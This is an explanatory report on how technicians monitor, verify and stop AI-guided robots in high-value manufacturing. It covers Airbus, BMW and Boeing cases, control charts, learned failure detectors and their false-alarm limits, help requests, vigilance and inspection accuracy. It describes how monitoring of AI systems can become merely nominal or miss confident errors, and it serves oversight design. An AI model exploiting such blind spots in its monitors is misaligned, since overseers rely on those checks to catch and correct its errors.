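# Human technician oversight of AI-guided robots in high-value manufacturing

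## What AI-guided robots and their technicians do in high-value factories

Technicians, the skilled workers responsible for a robot's operation and output, oversee AI-guided robots in factories by watching them, checking what they make, and stopping or correcting them when they go wrong. In some plants, inspectors and maintenance staff share this work. An AI-guided robot's movements or decisions depend on a machine-learned model (software whose behaviour comes from training on examples) and not only on a fixed program.

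High-value manufacturing is best defined by the cost of an error. A lot of expensive work has already gone into a fuselage section when a robot starts drilling it, so a bad hole means a costly repair or expensive scrap. Tolerances are tight, and batches are small, which leaves few parts to practise on. Some defects also surface only in service. For example, a hole with a rough wall can hold its fastener well at first and start a crack years later. Car manufacturing fits this description less neatly, since a plant may finish a car every minute, but errors there are costly because the same battery module fault can be repeated in thousands of vehicles before anyone finds it.

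A small error rate per step also becomes a large one per part. *Embodied AI for Smart Robotic Cells in Manufacturing Applications* (Gupta, 2025) gives the example of a robot that gets 99% of its steps right on a part that needs 200 steps. It would average 200 × 0.01 = 2 errors per part. If errors are independent, the chance of a part having none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A text generator that gets ten words wrong in a thousand-word letter still saves its user time, but a part with two errors has to be repaired or scrapped. Gupta, who co-founded a company that sells AI-guided robotic cells, concludes that many physical applications need error probabilities below one in a million. At one error per million steps, about one in 5,000 of these 200-step parts would have an error.

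### From camera image to recorded hole

A conventional industrial robot repeats a motion that an engineer programmed. This is economical in mass production, where the programming cost is spread over a huge number of identical parts and the plant can keep incoming parts so uniform that the robot hardly needs to sense them. It is much less economical when the part changes every few minutes. Aircraft are especially hard to automate, which Arnold and Coudray (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning & Robotics Foundation Models*, a presentation from Airbus's robotics and AI researchers, attribute to the size of the product, the customisation of each one, the safety standards and the accuracy required. They report that only 7% of operations in Airbus's commercial aircraft business are automated. They want a robot that can work on each aircraft as built, which always differs slightly from the drawings.

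A hypothetical but typical example is a robot drilling fastener holes along a fuselage panel. A camera on the drilling head photographs the panel, and software sends the image to the model along with the positions and speeds of the robot's joints. The model returns the position and angle of the next hole, the drill's feed rate, and perhaps a confidence score for the estimate. A controller, which is ordinary programmed software, converts these numbers into joint motions and rejects any that break a fixed limit on reach, speed or force. The robot then moves and drills while sensors log the thrust on the bit. Finally, the system enters the hole's number, position, time and completion status in the production record.

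AI guides robots in different ways. In one line of research that Arnold and Coudray describe, a neural network learns by trial and error in simulation to turn camera images and joint readings directly into motion. In another, a pretrained model takes an image and a written instruction and outputs the robot's next action.

The controller reports a fault when the robot crosses a preset limit, but a wrong output from the model may not cross one. For example, a smear of sealant that resembles a reference mark can lead the model to give a hole position two millimetres off, which the robot can drill as easily as the correct one. If the production record stores the position that the controller commanded, it will not show the error. The Aerospace Technology Institute's *AI for Aerospace* (2026), a guide for the British industry written with the consultancy Capgemini, says that developers build such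 models to be "mostly right, most of the time", and that nothing guarantees that a given output is correct.

Programmed robots also make silent errors, for instance when a clamp has slipped. But a program tends to repeat its mistakes, so technicians can catch many of them by carefully measuring the first part in a batch. A learned model's errors depend on the camera images, which can vary from part to part, so a good first part is weaker evidence that later parts will be good.

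Designers can make the software flag some of these silent errors. Gupta wants it to compare incoming sensor data with the model's training data, lower its confidence when the two differ, and ask a person for help if a mistake would be serious. He also wants it to check readings against known physics. Pressing a sanding tool harder must bend the part more, so a reading that contradicts this probably means a bad sensor or a loose clamp. These requirements are sensible, but they still miss inputs that only appear to resemble the training data.

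Now suppose the drill bit has worn. It still goes where the model sends it, but it needs more thrust, runs hotter and leaves burrs and a rougher wall. The thrust stays just under the limit at which the controller would stop. The model also rates the bit's condition from the thrust signal, but it rates this bit as good because its training data included few bits worn in this way. No alarm sounds, and holes 214, 215 and 216 go into the record as complete.

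### Airbus and BMW in 2026

Airbus uses two drilling robots on the A320 family. *Expanding the role of robotics and automation*, published by Airbus, says the Medium-Sized Drilling Robot is three times smaller than the industry standard and does 87% of the drilling on pre-assembly lines, where workers build sections such as fuselages and tail planes. Flextrack travels along rails that crews can take apart and refit around an aircraft, and Airbus intends to put it on every single-aisle pre-assembly line. The company says both robots use artificial intelligence to act with purpose, but it does not say which decisions a learned model makes. Some operators move to more complicated tasks, and others can switch to managing robots. Airbus does not describe how those managers check finished holes, the part of their work that matters most for oversight.

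CabinMarker is a four-kilogram robot that marks seat positions on the cabin floor. Airbus says it does the job in 30 minutes, compared with 150 for a worker on hands and knees. A handful of operators drive it. It received its industrial certification in December 2025, and Airbus scheduled the first two units for the A321 final assembly line in Toulouse in late 2026. Nothing in the company's description requires a learned model, so CabinMarker may well be a programmed robot rather than an AI-guided one. Airbus engineers are considering replacing the pen with a camera so that the robot could look for corrosion. Its errors would then be harder to notice, because a misplaced pen mark is visible to the next worker, while missed corrosion would not appear in the report and a technician would have to inspect the metal again to find it.

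BMW's plant in Leipzig is testing AEON, a wheeled humanoid robot from the Swiss-based firm Hexagon Robotics, for high-voltage battery assembly and component manufacturing. BMW had earlier piloted a humanoid robot at its Spartanburg plant in the United States. The BMW Group introduces such robots in four stages: an assessment on paper, laboratory trials on real production tasks, a test deployment in a plant, and a pilot. AEON's first test deployment was in December 2025. *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026), from the news agency dpa-AFX, reported the start of the pilot phase in June. In the same month, Hexagon Robotics' *New milestone with BMW Group* (2026) announced that AEON had begun production tasks while still training for others. Battery assembly had not yet moved from a development space, the "Innovation Garage", to the factory floor, and the company planned deployment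 in production by the end of the year. This is a trial with two robots, so it is not evidence about routine operation.

Some employees teach the AEON robot by steering it remotely through a task while the system records their movements. Hexagon's president, Arnaud Robert, said at the launch that about 20 demonstrations are enough, according to BMWBLOG, an enthusiast site that attended. BMW's specialists had recorded about 2,000 for a single bin-picking task. The tasks may not be comparable, but a plant planning its training effort should probably keep the larger number in mind. According to BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026), other employees "steer workflows, check quality" and help decide how the robot is used.

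Robots are also taking on some of the checking. At the launch, AEON scanned a car door for surface defects and assembly tolerances with no human input, at a resolution of 50 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Robert told the audience that Hexagon sees "very, very little hallucination" because it trains the models on curated factory data. An inspector would want an actual error rate. BMW's production-network chief, Michael Nikolaides, said the company deliberately avoids "black box models" in live production. Models trained on demonstrations are usually hard to inspect, so it's unclear how far BMW can keep to that rule as more of them come into use. BMWBLOG lists the five criteria by which BMW judges each project as industrial manageability, security, economic viability, integration capability and scalability, none of which explicitly mentions whether a worker can catch the robot's mistakes.

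### Monitoring, verifying and intervening

The technician's work consists of three activities. One is monitoring, which means following the robot while it works and comparing what it does with its normal range, the process values, part conditions and situations for which the plant has approved it. At the drill, a technician might watch the thrust rise gradually over fifty holes. One person often monitors several robots, and the fan-out is the number they can supervise before the robots wait too long for attention.

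Verifying means examining the product, usually at a quality checkpoint, where a part may move on only after a person or instrument has made and recorded a specified check. A defective part that passes is called an escape, and a good part that fails is called a false reject. Tightening the check to prevent escapes generally produces more false rejects. Verifying the drilled panel means putting a gauge in the hole and feeling for a burr, rather than relying on the record, where the job is already marked "complete".

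A technician intervenes by pausing, stopping, correcting, overriding or taking over from a robot. Stop authority is a worker's recognised right to halt production without prior permission. Stopping a robot that has a worn drill bit is easy, but someone must also change the bit and hold back every part it has drilled since the last good check.

Automation bias and complacency weaken technicians' oversight of robots. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Complacency is the tendency to check a machine less when it has usually worked well.

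Employers sometimes ask for something close to the first habit, and with reason. The Aerospace Technology Institute describes CAM Assist, software that writes up to 80% of the cutting program even for a highly complex machined part, and advises that users must trust its output and "resist the urge to override it" where its approach differs from theirs. An experienced programmer may well reject a good tool path because it looks unfamiliar, but would feel the same urge to override if the software had made a mistake.

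Oversight is meaningful when the technician can notice, judge and correct a robot's errors in time, and does so at a known rate. It is nominal when the plant assigns and records it but it would not change the outcome when the robot errs. The rota and signed sheets can look the same in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to use a seeded defect, a known fault deliberately placed in the work to see whether anyone catches it.

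### What the technician at the drill needs

In their 2018 philosophical account of meaningful human control, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A robot that keeps drilling with a worn bit does not meet this condition. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands both the system and their own moral responsibility for it. If nobody at a plant understands the bit rating, the plant fails this second condition.

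In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the overseer, which makes their account easier to apply on a shop floor. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that a person oversees effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. At the drill, this means having a working stop control and being able to change the bit and keep the panel from moving on. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to do something. A broken stop button is one. Flagging hole 214 is another if the workplace disregards the technician's actions by default and a supervisor releases the panel anyway. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole line for no reason. A stop that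 would earn the technician a reprimand falls somewhere between the two.

**Epistemic access** is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what would avert the risk. The technician has to know what a worn bit does to a hole, how many holes the current bit has cut, and that the bit rating is an estimate from thrust, not a measurement of the cutting edge. If the screen shows only a green light, the technician has no reason to press the stop button, even if it works.

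**Self-control** means that the person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Hitting the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures someone, counts. Sleep deprivation can remove self-control, and so can boredom. The paper's example is supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. A technician six hours into a night shift, after two thousand good holes, is in much the same position. The design of the job can therefore remove self-control without any lapse of character.

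A technician has **fitting intentions** if they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their proper weight. A technician whose bonus depends on panels per shift may feel a burr, know what it means, and do nothing about it.

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as meeting the first three conditions. By that definition, a technician who had only the green light was not morally responsible for hole 214, despite the signature on the sheet. They caution against applying the definition in law, which has its own rules on duties and liability.

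They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting needs. That is reasonable in a conceptual paper, but a factory has to decide how much it needs. A plant could give its technician a working stop, a clear thrust display, sensible shifts and no bonus for speed, and still not know whether that person catches nine worn bits in ten or only five.

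## How technicians monitor robots, and how many they can watch

While a robot is working, technicians get most of their information about it from sensors. On a drilling robot, a force sensor behind the spindle measures how hard the drill pushes. The spindle motor's current indicates the torque, which rises when chips clog the grooves of the bit. An accelerometer picks up vibration, such as the chatter from a loose clamp, and a camera photographs each hole. Software reduces this data to a few numbers per hole and raises an alarm when one falls outside its limits. The technician then has to decide whether the alarm indicates a real problem.

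Some information never reaches technicians. A brief spike in thrust disappears if the software keeps only the average, and a photograph from above shows the rim of a hole but not its wall. Technicians have to use the remaining numbers to tell a worn bit from ordinary variation.

### Control charts

The usual tool for this is the control chart, which plots one measurement per part between two limits. The limits are normally set three standard deviations either side of the average for a healthy process. If peak thrust with a sharp bit averages 400 newtons with a standard deviation of 10, the limits are 370 and 430 newtons. If the measurements are normally distributed, 0.27% of those from a healthy process will still fall outside the limits, which is one false alarm in about 370 holes.

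Now the bit wears, and the average thrust rises by one sigma to 410 newtons. A hole triggers the alarm only if its thrust is at least two sigma above the new average, which happens about 2.28% of the time. The alarm therefore takes about 44 holes (1/0.0228) to go off on average. All 44 are suspect, so someone has to find and inspect them.

Watching more signals makes false alarms more frequent. With twenty independent signals, the chance that a healthy cycle stays inside every limit is 0.9973²⁰, or about 94.7%, so a false alarm occurs about every 19 cycles. Engineers can restore the rate to one false alarm in 370 cycles by widening every limit to about 3.8 sigma, but a one-sigma rise in thrust would then take about 400 holes to detect. Real signals are rarely independent. Thrust and torque tend to rise together, so false alarms are somewhat rarer than calculated here and occur in clusters.

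Two simpler changes to the chart improve detection. If the chart plots the average of four holes, the sigma of each plotted point halves to 5 newtons, and the same rise shows up after about six points, or 25 holes. A cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small deviations in the same direction, typically needs about ten holes and still gives fewer false alarms than the plain chart. But a bit's thrust normally rises as it wears, so the limits have to follow the expected wear curve. Thrust charts also can't detect a well-drilled hole that is in the wrong place.

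### Most alarms are false when failures are rare

Suppose one cycle in 500 fails, and a detector catches 95% of failures but gives a false alarm on 2% of good cycles. In 10,000 cycles, 20 fail, and the detector catches 19 of them. It also gives about 200 false alarms on the 9,980 good cycles. Only 19 of roughly 219 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

A technician who assumes that an alarm is false will be right nine times out of ten. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.19%, a tenth of its present level. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review *Humans and Automation* identifies false alarms as a common reason people neglect automation, and adds that designers often set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition is. Telling technicians to take every such alarm seriously probably won't help for long, because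 they have good reason to be sceptical.

### Failure detectors for learned robots

Force and vibration limits miss many of a learned model's errors. For example, a gripper that misses the part and closes on air produces no unusual force. Researchers have therefore built detectors that monitor the model's inputs, outputs and internal activity. Nearly all the evidence on these detectors comes from laboratories and simulators rather than production lines.

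*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. As the robot works, a small neural network uses the values in the model's last layer to produce a failure score. The researchers trained the detector on successful and failed runs, then tested it on new tasks. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is equivalent to guessing and 100 means perfect separation of failed from successful runs. In simulation, the better version averaged 78 on new tasks, compared with 74 for the best earlier method. Scores based on the model's confidence in its own outputs averaged 54 to 62. A plant that shows technicians a model's confidence should therefore first check that it predicts failure.

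To turn a failure score into an alarm, someone must set a threshold. Most recent detectors use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from past runs. In the simplest version of this method, engineers record the highest score in each run and choose a threshold that most runs never reach. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets this threshold at the 90th percentile. Scores rise and fall naturally during a task, for instance when the gripper first touches a part, so *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* (2026) use successful runs to calculate a threshold that changes from moment to moment.

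The method guarantees that the detector will give a false alarm on no more than a chosen share of new good runs, provided those runs resemble the calibration runs. A new good run has a 1 in (n + 1) chance of scoring higher than all n calibration runs, so a plant needs at least 99 successful runs to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1%. Guaranteeing the 0.19% rate from the alarm example would take more than 500. A car plant can collect that many in a day, while an aircraft plant may take months for each type of panel.

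The guarantee does not cover missed failures. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) explain in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that a limit on misses would require examples of failures, which are often dangerous or expensive to produce. Their detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the camera images look unfamiliar and the model's proposed actions vary widely. They calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones, folding a rope and pushing a chair. With a sensitive threshold, it caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm on 65% of successful runs, compared with 72% and 84% with a less sensitive one. The tests deliberately included altered objects and positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover but a factory would also encounter.

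*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) reports that lighting, clutter and new objects can all make a threshold unreliable. It proposes deliberately disturbing the scene, by adding stray objects or rewording instructions, and including those runs in training and calibration. On a real arm with one model, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real, from 0.41 to 0.54. Flagging every run would have scored 0.73, because most runs failed. With a second model, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every run. Disturbing the scene helps, but these detectors are still some way from being reliable enough for technicians when, for example, a supplier changes the colour of a sealant.

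Even an accurate alarm may not be worth acting on. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of simulated robots throughout 1,562 runs, then replayed the runs from those points with and without an intervention. For one model, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained any point from which carrying on would probably have succeeded. Allowing a scripted recovery, in which the arm froze, let go if necessary and backed off, raised this to 34. The alarms often came late. One monitor, which timed how long the arm had gone without moving more than a centimetre, caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220.

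They also worked out how many false alarms an operator can afford. The break-even rate is

f* = p/(1 − p) × (average saving per failure) / (cost per false alarm),

where p is the share of runs that fail. An alarm in their model stops the robot, resets the scene and starts again. With 11–14% of runs failing, even a perfect detector that spotted every failure at once could afford false alarms on only 2.0–3.3% of good runs. None of the real monitors was cheaper than never intervening on the two main test sets, and a detector of the *SAFE* type that they had set to 5% false alarms produced 26.5% on new data. Results were better on a deliberately weakened robot that failed a third of the time.

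High-value manufacturing differs from this simulation in two ways that have opposite effects on the acceptable false-alarm rate. First, failures are rarer. If one run in 500 failed, the same formula would allow an otherwise perfect detector false alarms on only about 0.04% of good runs. Second, a failure can ruin a valuable part, whereas a simulated failure only takes time and a reset. If a prompt alarm also saved a part worth fifty resets, the acceptable rate would rise to about 9%. A detector with a 2% false-alarm rate could then easily be worth using on a fuselage panel, but nine in ten of its alarms would still be false, and the technician might well have stopped responding.

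Some results are more encouraging. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports 40 trials with a real robot packing reels. The monitor caught 15 of 18 failures, the robot recovered by itself from 13 of those 15, and no false alarm triggered a recovery. With only 40 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 7%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, combines a fast check for erratic motion with a slower check on task progress, and finds that the pair works better than either alone.

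Other researchers have used a general-purpose AI model as the supervisor. In *Body and Soul* (2026), the model detected problems more easily than it corrected them. It intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that the robot failed both with and without its help. In one apparent false alarm, it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

These detectors all depend on labels that mark earlier runs as good or bad. If nobody gauged the holes drilled with worn bits and the plant counted them as successes, the detector will learn that a worn bit is normal. Testing the detector with a seeded defect, such as a deliberately worn bit, would reveal this.

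### Robots that ask for help

A help request is an alarm that also requires the robot to make a judgement, since it should stop and call only when a person is likely to help. Plus One Robotics makes vision systems for sorting parcels in warehouses. When the software's confidence falls below a threshold, a remote worker looks through the robot's camera and tells it which parcel to pick. The company's chief executive, Erik Nieves, told Robotics 24/7 in 2024 that a stopped robot is seldom broken and that "most of the time, it's just confused".

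A confidence threshold works only as well as the confidence estimate. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review, discusses a system that requests correction when a model is uncertain about the individual tokens (units of output) that encode its actions, and warns that such results are highly sensitive to calibration and the choice of threshold. The near-chance scores for confidence in *SAFE* suggest the same. Such a robot will not request correction when it is confidently wrong, as when the drilling robot mistook the smear of sealant for a reference mark.

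Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, compared a fixed rule for requesting help with a learned method. Their 20 participants, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors rather than working in a factory. Under the fixed rule, which resembles many used in industry, the robot called for help if it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored no new ground in 10 seconds. The researchers trained the learned method on 134 simulated missions, rewarding requests that led to a useful intervention. Each participant completed three ten-minute sessions, one with no help requests and one with each method, while also checking the robot's photographs of objects.

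| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by a useful intervention | none | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned requests were fewer and better, but participants rated the two kinds of alert almost equally useful and trusted the robot no more when it used the learned requests. Managers who choose an alarm system based on technicians' preferences could easily miss a difference of this size.

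Copying the design into a factory would need care. It rewards exploring new ground, and a similar measure of progress could reward a robot for drilling holes in the wrong place. The training also discourages the robot from asking for help when a person is unlikely to give it, which saves effort on a scouting mission. On a production line, however, technicians may need to know about a problem they can't fix immediately so they can hold back the part.

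Requests can also vary in how much effort they take to answer. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the robot first asks a clarifying question, which takes a person little effort, and requests hands-on correction only if none of the actions it can generate would do the task. This required less human intervention than the older methods in the test. A drilling robot could send a photograph and ask "Is this the reference mark?" before it stops the line.

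### Vigilance and complacency

Alarms and requests matter because people are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had observers spend two hours watching a pointer that moved in steps like a clock hand and reporting the occasional jump of twice the usual length. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it appears even in motivated people with nothing else to do.

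Complacency, by contrast, depends on how reliable the machine has been. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

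After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. The study compared steady and changing reliability, not high and low reliability, so even a mediocre machine may make its supervisor less watchful if its reliability stays constant. In a second comparison, participants who had only the monitoring to do caught failures very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability.

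That last result matters most for factories, where monitoring is seldom a technician's only task. A technician who changes bits, fills in records and watches five other robots is much like the busy participants. Participants in Jiang and colleagues' study similarly said that alerts helped most while they were busy checking photographs.

Other parts of the experiment are less like factory work. The participants faced many failures in a short time and had nothing at stake, whereas a technician may go weeks without a serious fault and knows what a scrapped panel costs. Rarer failures probably make complacency worse and higher stakes probably reduce it, but the experiment did not measure the net effect. A technician can also check a hole with a gauge, while the participants could not physically inspect their simulated engine. The result does justify varying the work, for example by planting defects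 at irregular intervals. This would make the robot's apparent reliability vary and show the plant how many faults its technicians catch.

### How many robots one technician can watch

A common formula for fan-out uses two times. Neglect time is how long a robot runs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person takes to deal with it when it needs some:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

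If a robot runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of a technician's attention, one technician can handle 20/4 + 1 = 6 robots. While one robot runs, the technician has time to attend to the other five.

Nieves says one person can watch more parcel robots if interventions are shorter or less frequent. His remote workers take about six seconds per request, and he doesn't expect that to fall much. His robots pick at least 25 parcels a minute. If one pick in 100 needed help, each robot would run for four minutes between requests and, by the formula, one person could watch 41 robots. Warehouse ratios are a poor guide to aircraft work because changing a drill bit and quarantining a panel takes longer than six seconds.

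The formula also assumes that robots stop one at a time. Six robots at 4 minutes each fill the technician's 24-minute cycle, so the formula holds only if each robot stops just as the technician finishes with the previous one. Real robots stop at random and sometimes together. A finite-source queue, a standard model of machines that share one repairer, shows the resulting delays.

If running times and interaction times follow exponential distributions with averages of 20 and 4 minutes, and the technician takes robots in the order in which they stop, the probability that n of N robots are out of action is proportional to N!/(N − n)! × (4/20)ⁿ. For six robots, these terms add up to about 5.21. The term for n = 0 is 1, so the technician is free 1/5.21, or 19%, of the time and busy for 81%. At 4 minutes per intervention, the technician completes 0.202 interventions a minute, so each robot gets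 one every 6/0.202 = 29.7 minutes on average. In that time, it runs for 20 minutes, waits for 5.7 and receives attention for 4.

| Robots | Average wait per stop (minutes) | Stops that find the technician busy | Technician's time taken up | Robots running, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 32% | 47% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 60% | 72% | 3.6 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 72% | 81% | 4.0 |

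The sixth robot raises the average number of robots running by less than 0.5. A plant might still want it if robots are cheap and technicians scarce, but it leaves the technician less time to inspect holes. A technician with three robots has about half the shift free for monitoring and gauging, while one with six has less than a fifth, in scattered gaps of a few minutes.

Waits would be shorter if interventions all took close to 4 minutes, and longer if a bad batch of panels stopped several robots at once. When an alarm does not halt the robot, it keeps drilling while it waits for a technician. At two holes a minute, a 5.7-minute wait adds about 11 suspect holes.

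False alarms also take up the technician's time. The detector in the earlier example gives an alarm about every 46 cycles, so six robots on one-minute cycles would produce one roughly every eight minutes, and nine in ten would be false. If each alarm took 4 minutes to investigate, the technician would spend half the shift investigating alarms.

A more basic problem is that both the formula and the queue count only robots that stop or call. A robot that makes a silent error needs no interaction time, so it appears safe to neglect. If a manufacturer reduces help requests by making the model more confident, the calculated fan-out rises whether or not the work has improved. Plants should therefore set aside time for checking robots that have not called, and subtract it before calculating how many robots a technician can monitor. Without these checks, technicians will also get less practice at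 intervening as requests become rare.

### BMW's Spartanburg pilot

BMW's first humanoid pilot, at Spartanburg in South Carolina, shows how little companies publish about technician monitoring. The robot, Figure 02 from the American company Figure AI, put sheet-metal parts on a fixture for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment on ten-hour weekday shifts, with more than 1,250 hours of running time and over 90,000 parts loaded. According to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025), two robots took part.

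Figure required a cycle time of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. The robot also had to place all three parts correctly, within 5 millimetres, in more than 99% of cycles per shift. The target for interventions, which Figure defined as the number of times a person must pause or reset the robot, was zero per shift.

Figure did not publish how often people intervened, though its post refers to "every intervention logged", so the counts presumably exist. Assembly Magazine also noted that Figure shared no data on how well the robots met the three goals. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, which over 1,250 hours averages about 150 seconds per cycle. Some of that may be time spent waiting for the line, so the average doesn't show that the robots were too slow.

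A ten-hour shift has room for about 428 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot could load four parts wrongly and still exceed the 99% target. It could still record zero interventions if a worker reseated the part without pausing the robot, or if nobody noticed the error. A count of zero interventions is reassuring only alongside a count of errors that someone else found later. Without that second count, a target of zero also gives staff a reason not to pause the robot.

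BMW has continued with the successor, Figure 03. Boeriu (2026), in *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina*, reports that it has taken over parts sequencing at Spartanburg, which means putting components in the order the line needs them. The next worker should notice a wrong part fairly easily, so this is a sensible place to collect the intervention and error counts that were not published for the first pilot.

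### Boeing's 777 fuselage robots

Boeing's Fuselage Automated Upright Build, introduced on the 777 in 2015, shows what can happen when robots need too much human correction. Nothing in the accounts suggests that learned models guided these robots, so the case is a historical comparison and not evidence about AI. The robots worked together inside and outside upright fuselage panels, drilling holes and installing about 50,000 fasteners that mechanics had previously put in by hand.

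Boeing had trouble synchronizing the inside and outside robots. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line* (2019) cites a 2016 report of a surge in overtime and of jobs that workers had to finish after the aircraft left the factory. "It took years off my life," said Jason Clark, the vice president in charge of 777X production. In 2019 Boeing began replacing the robots with flex tracks, which are rail-mounted drilling machines much like Airbus's Flextrack. Mechanics insert the fasteners. A spokesman said the new method was more reliable and needed "less work by hand and less rework" than the robots. Reuters' *Boeing drops automation system used to build 777 jets* (2019) cites industry sources for the same problems.

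The reports therefore support the claim that human correction contributed to the withdrawal, but they also cite poor reliability and give no figures for rework hours or faulty holes. They also make the withdrawal sound larger than it was. Boeing's *777 Quality Information* says that the change applied to the forward and aft sections, and that robots still assemble the middle of the fuselage. Drilling in the forward and aft sections is still automated, using machines that Boeing already used on the 787, while the fastening went back to mechanics. Boeing says this left less handwork overall than when the robots were supposed to do both.

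## How a quality checkpoint works and what a human check adds

If nobody notices an error while the robot is working, the next chance to catch it is at a quality checkpoint. The check starts from a requirement, which for the holes in the fuselage panel might be a diameter between 6.35 and 6.40 millimetres and a burr no higher than 0.1 millimetres.

A vague requirement makes every later step unreliable. PharmTech (2010), a pharmaceutical trade magazine, described inspectors who rejected stoppers for spots so small that their supervisors couldn't see them. The company then defined a minimum spot size and gave each inspector a printed chart for comparison. Within one shift, the share of stoppers with spot defects fell back to its usual 2–5%.

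The next step is measurement. Instruments have some error, which matters most near a limit. Suppose a hole is 0.01 millimetres too wide and the gauge's readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.01 millimetres. The gauge will then show an acceptable diameter 16% of the time. A plant can compensate by tightening the acceptance limit, but it will then reject more good parts. With cameras, lighting also affects the result. *Engineering Framework for Intelligent Vision Inspection Systems (EF-IVIS)* (Rysiński and Jancarczyk, 2026) describes tests in which a vision system's detections changed between white, red, green and blue light, although the camera and part stayed in the same positions. A plant therefore has good reason to recheck the system after replacing a lamp.

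A person or software then accepts or rejects the part. Embrey (1976), in *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*, divides an inspector's work into four phases: taking in the evidence, deciding whether there is a defect, identifying its type, and acting on it. A technician may never look at a burr, or may look at it and judge it acceptable. Better lighting helps with the first problem, and clearer acceptance limits help with the second.

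The technician signs for the result. The statistician W. Edwards Deming argued in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) that the observer's name and the date can be important data, and that summary figures can rarely replace the measurements. If the technician records "6.38 mm, gauge 12", an engineer who later finds that gauge 12 was faulty can trace every hole it measured. A ticked box doesn't allow this, and it doesn't prove that anyone did the check, since technicians under pressure sometimes skip one and sign anyway.

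The technician quarantines a rejected part by tagging it and moving it to a locked area. If the part is too large to move easily, such as a fuselage panel, the technician instead blocks its serial number so that no station can work on it. Parts made since the last good check are also suspect. Because a learned model's errors are less regular than a conventional program's, engineers may also have to search the stored images for parts that look similar to the rejected one.

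Finally, engineers decide whether to rework the part, use it as it is, or scrap it, a decision manufacturers call the disposition. In aerospace, a material review board of design and quality engineers often makes this decision, because a technician can measure an oversized hole but usually can't calculate whether the fuselage will still carry its load. The board's decisions need careful handling as training data. If the board accepts an oversized hole because the load at that spot is low, and the hole is labeled "good" in the data, the model may learn to accept oversized holes everywhere.

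### How accurate inspectors are without AI

*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See et al., 2017) puts the error rate of most inspection tasks at 20–30%. Only very simple accept-or-reject tasks get down to about one error in a thousand.

Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for American nuclear weapons, tested 82 working inspectors on 140 precision parts with eight types of defect. Judi See reports in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* that they rejected 85% of the defective parts, compared with an industry average of about 80%, but also rejected 35% of the good parts.

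Signal detection theory explains why a catch rate means little without the false-reject rate. It separates how well an inspector can tell good parts from bad ones (sensitivity) from how much evidence the inspector wants before rejecting a part (the criterion). In the simplest version, with two normal distributions of equal width, the 85% catch rate and 35% false-reject rate imply that the distributions are 1.42 standard deviations apart. If the same inspectors raised their criterion until they rejected only 5% of good parts, they would catch only about 41% of defects. That figure is rough, partly because Embrey needed distributions of unequal width to fit his data from one inspection task.

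Accuracy also varies widely by type of defect, which an average does not show. In the preliminary results in See's 2014 slides, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*, it ranged from about 10% to about 90%.

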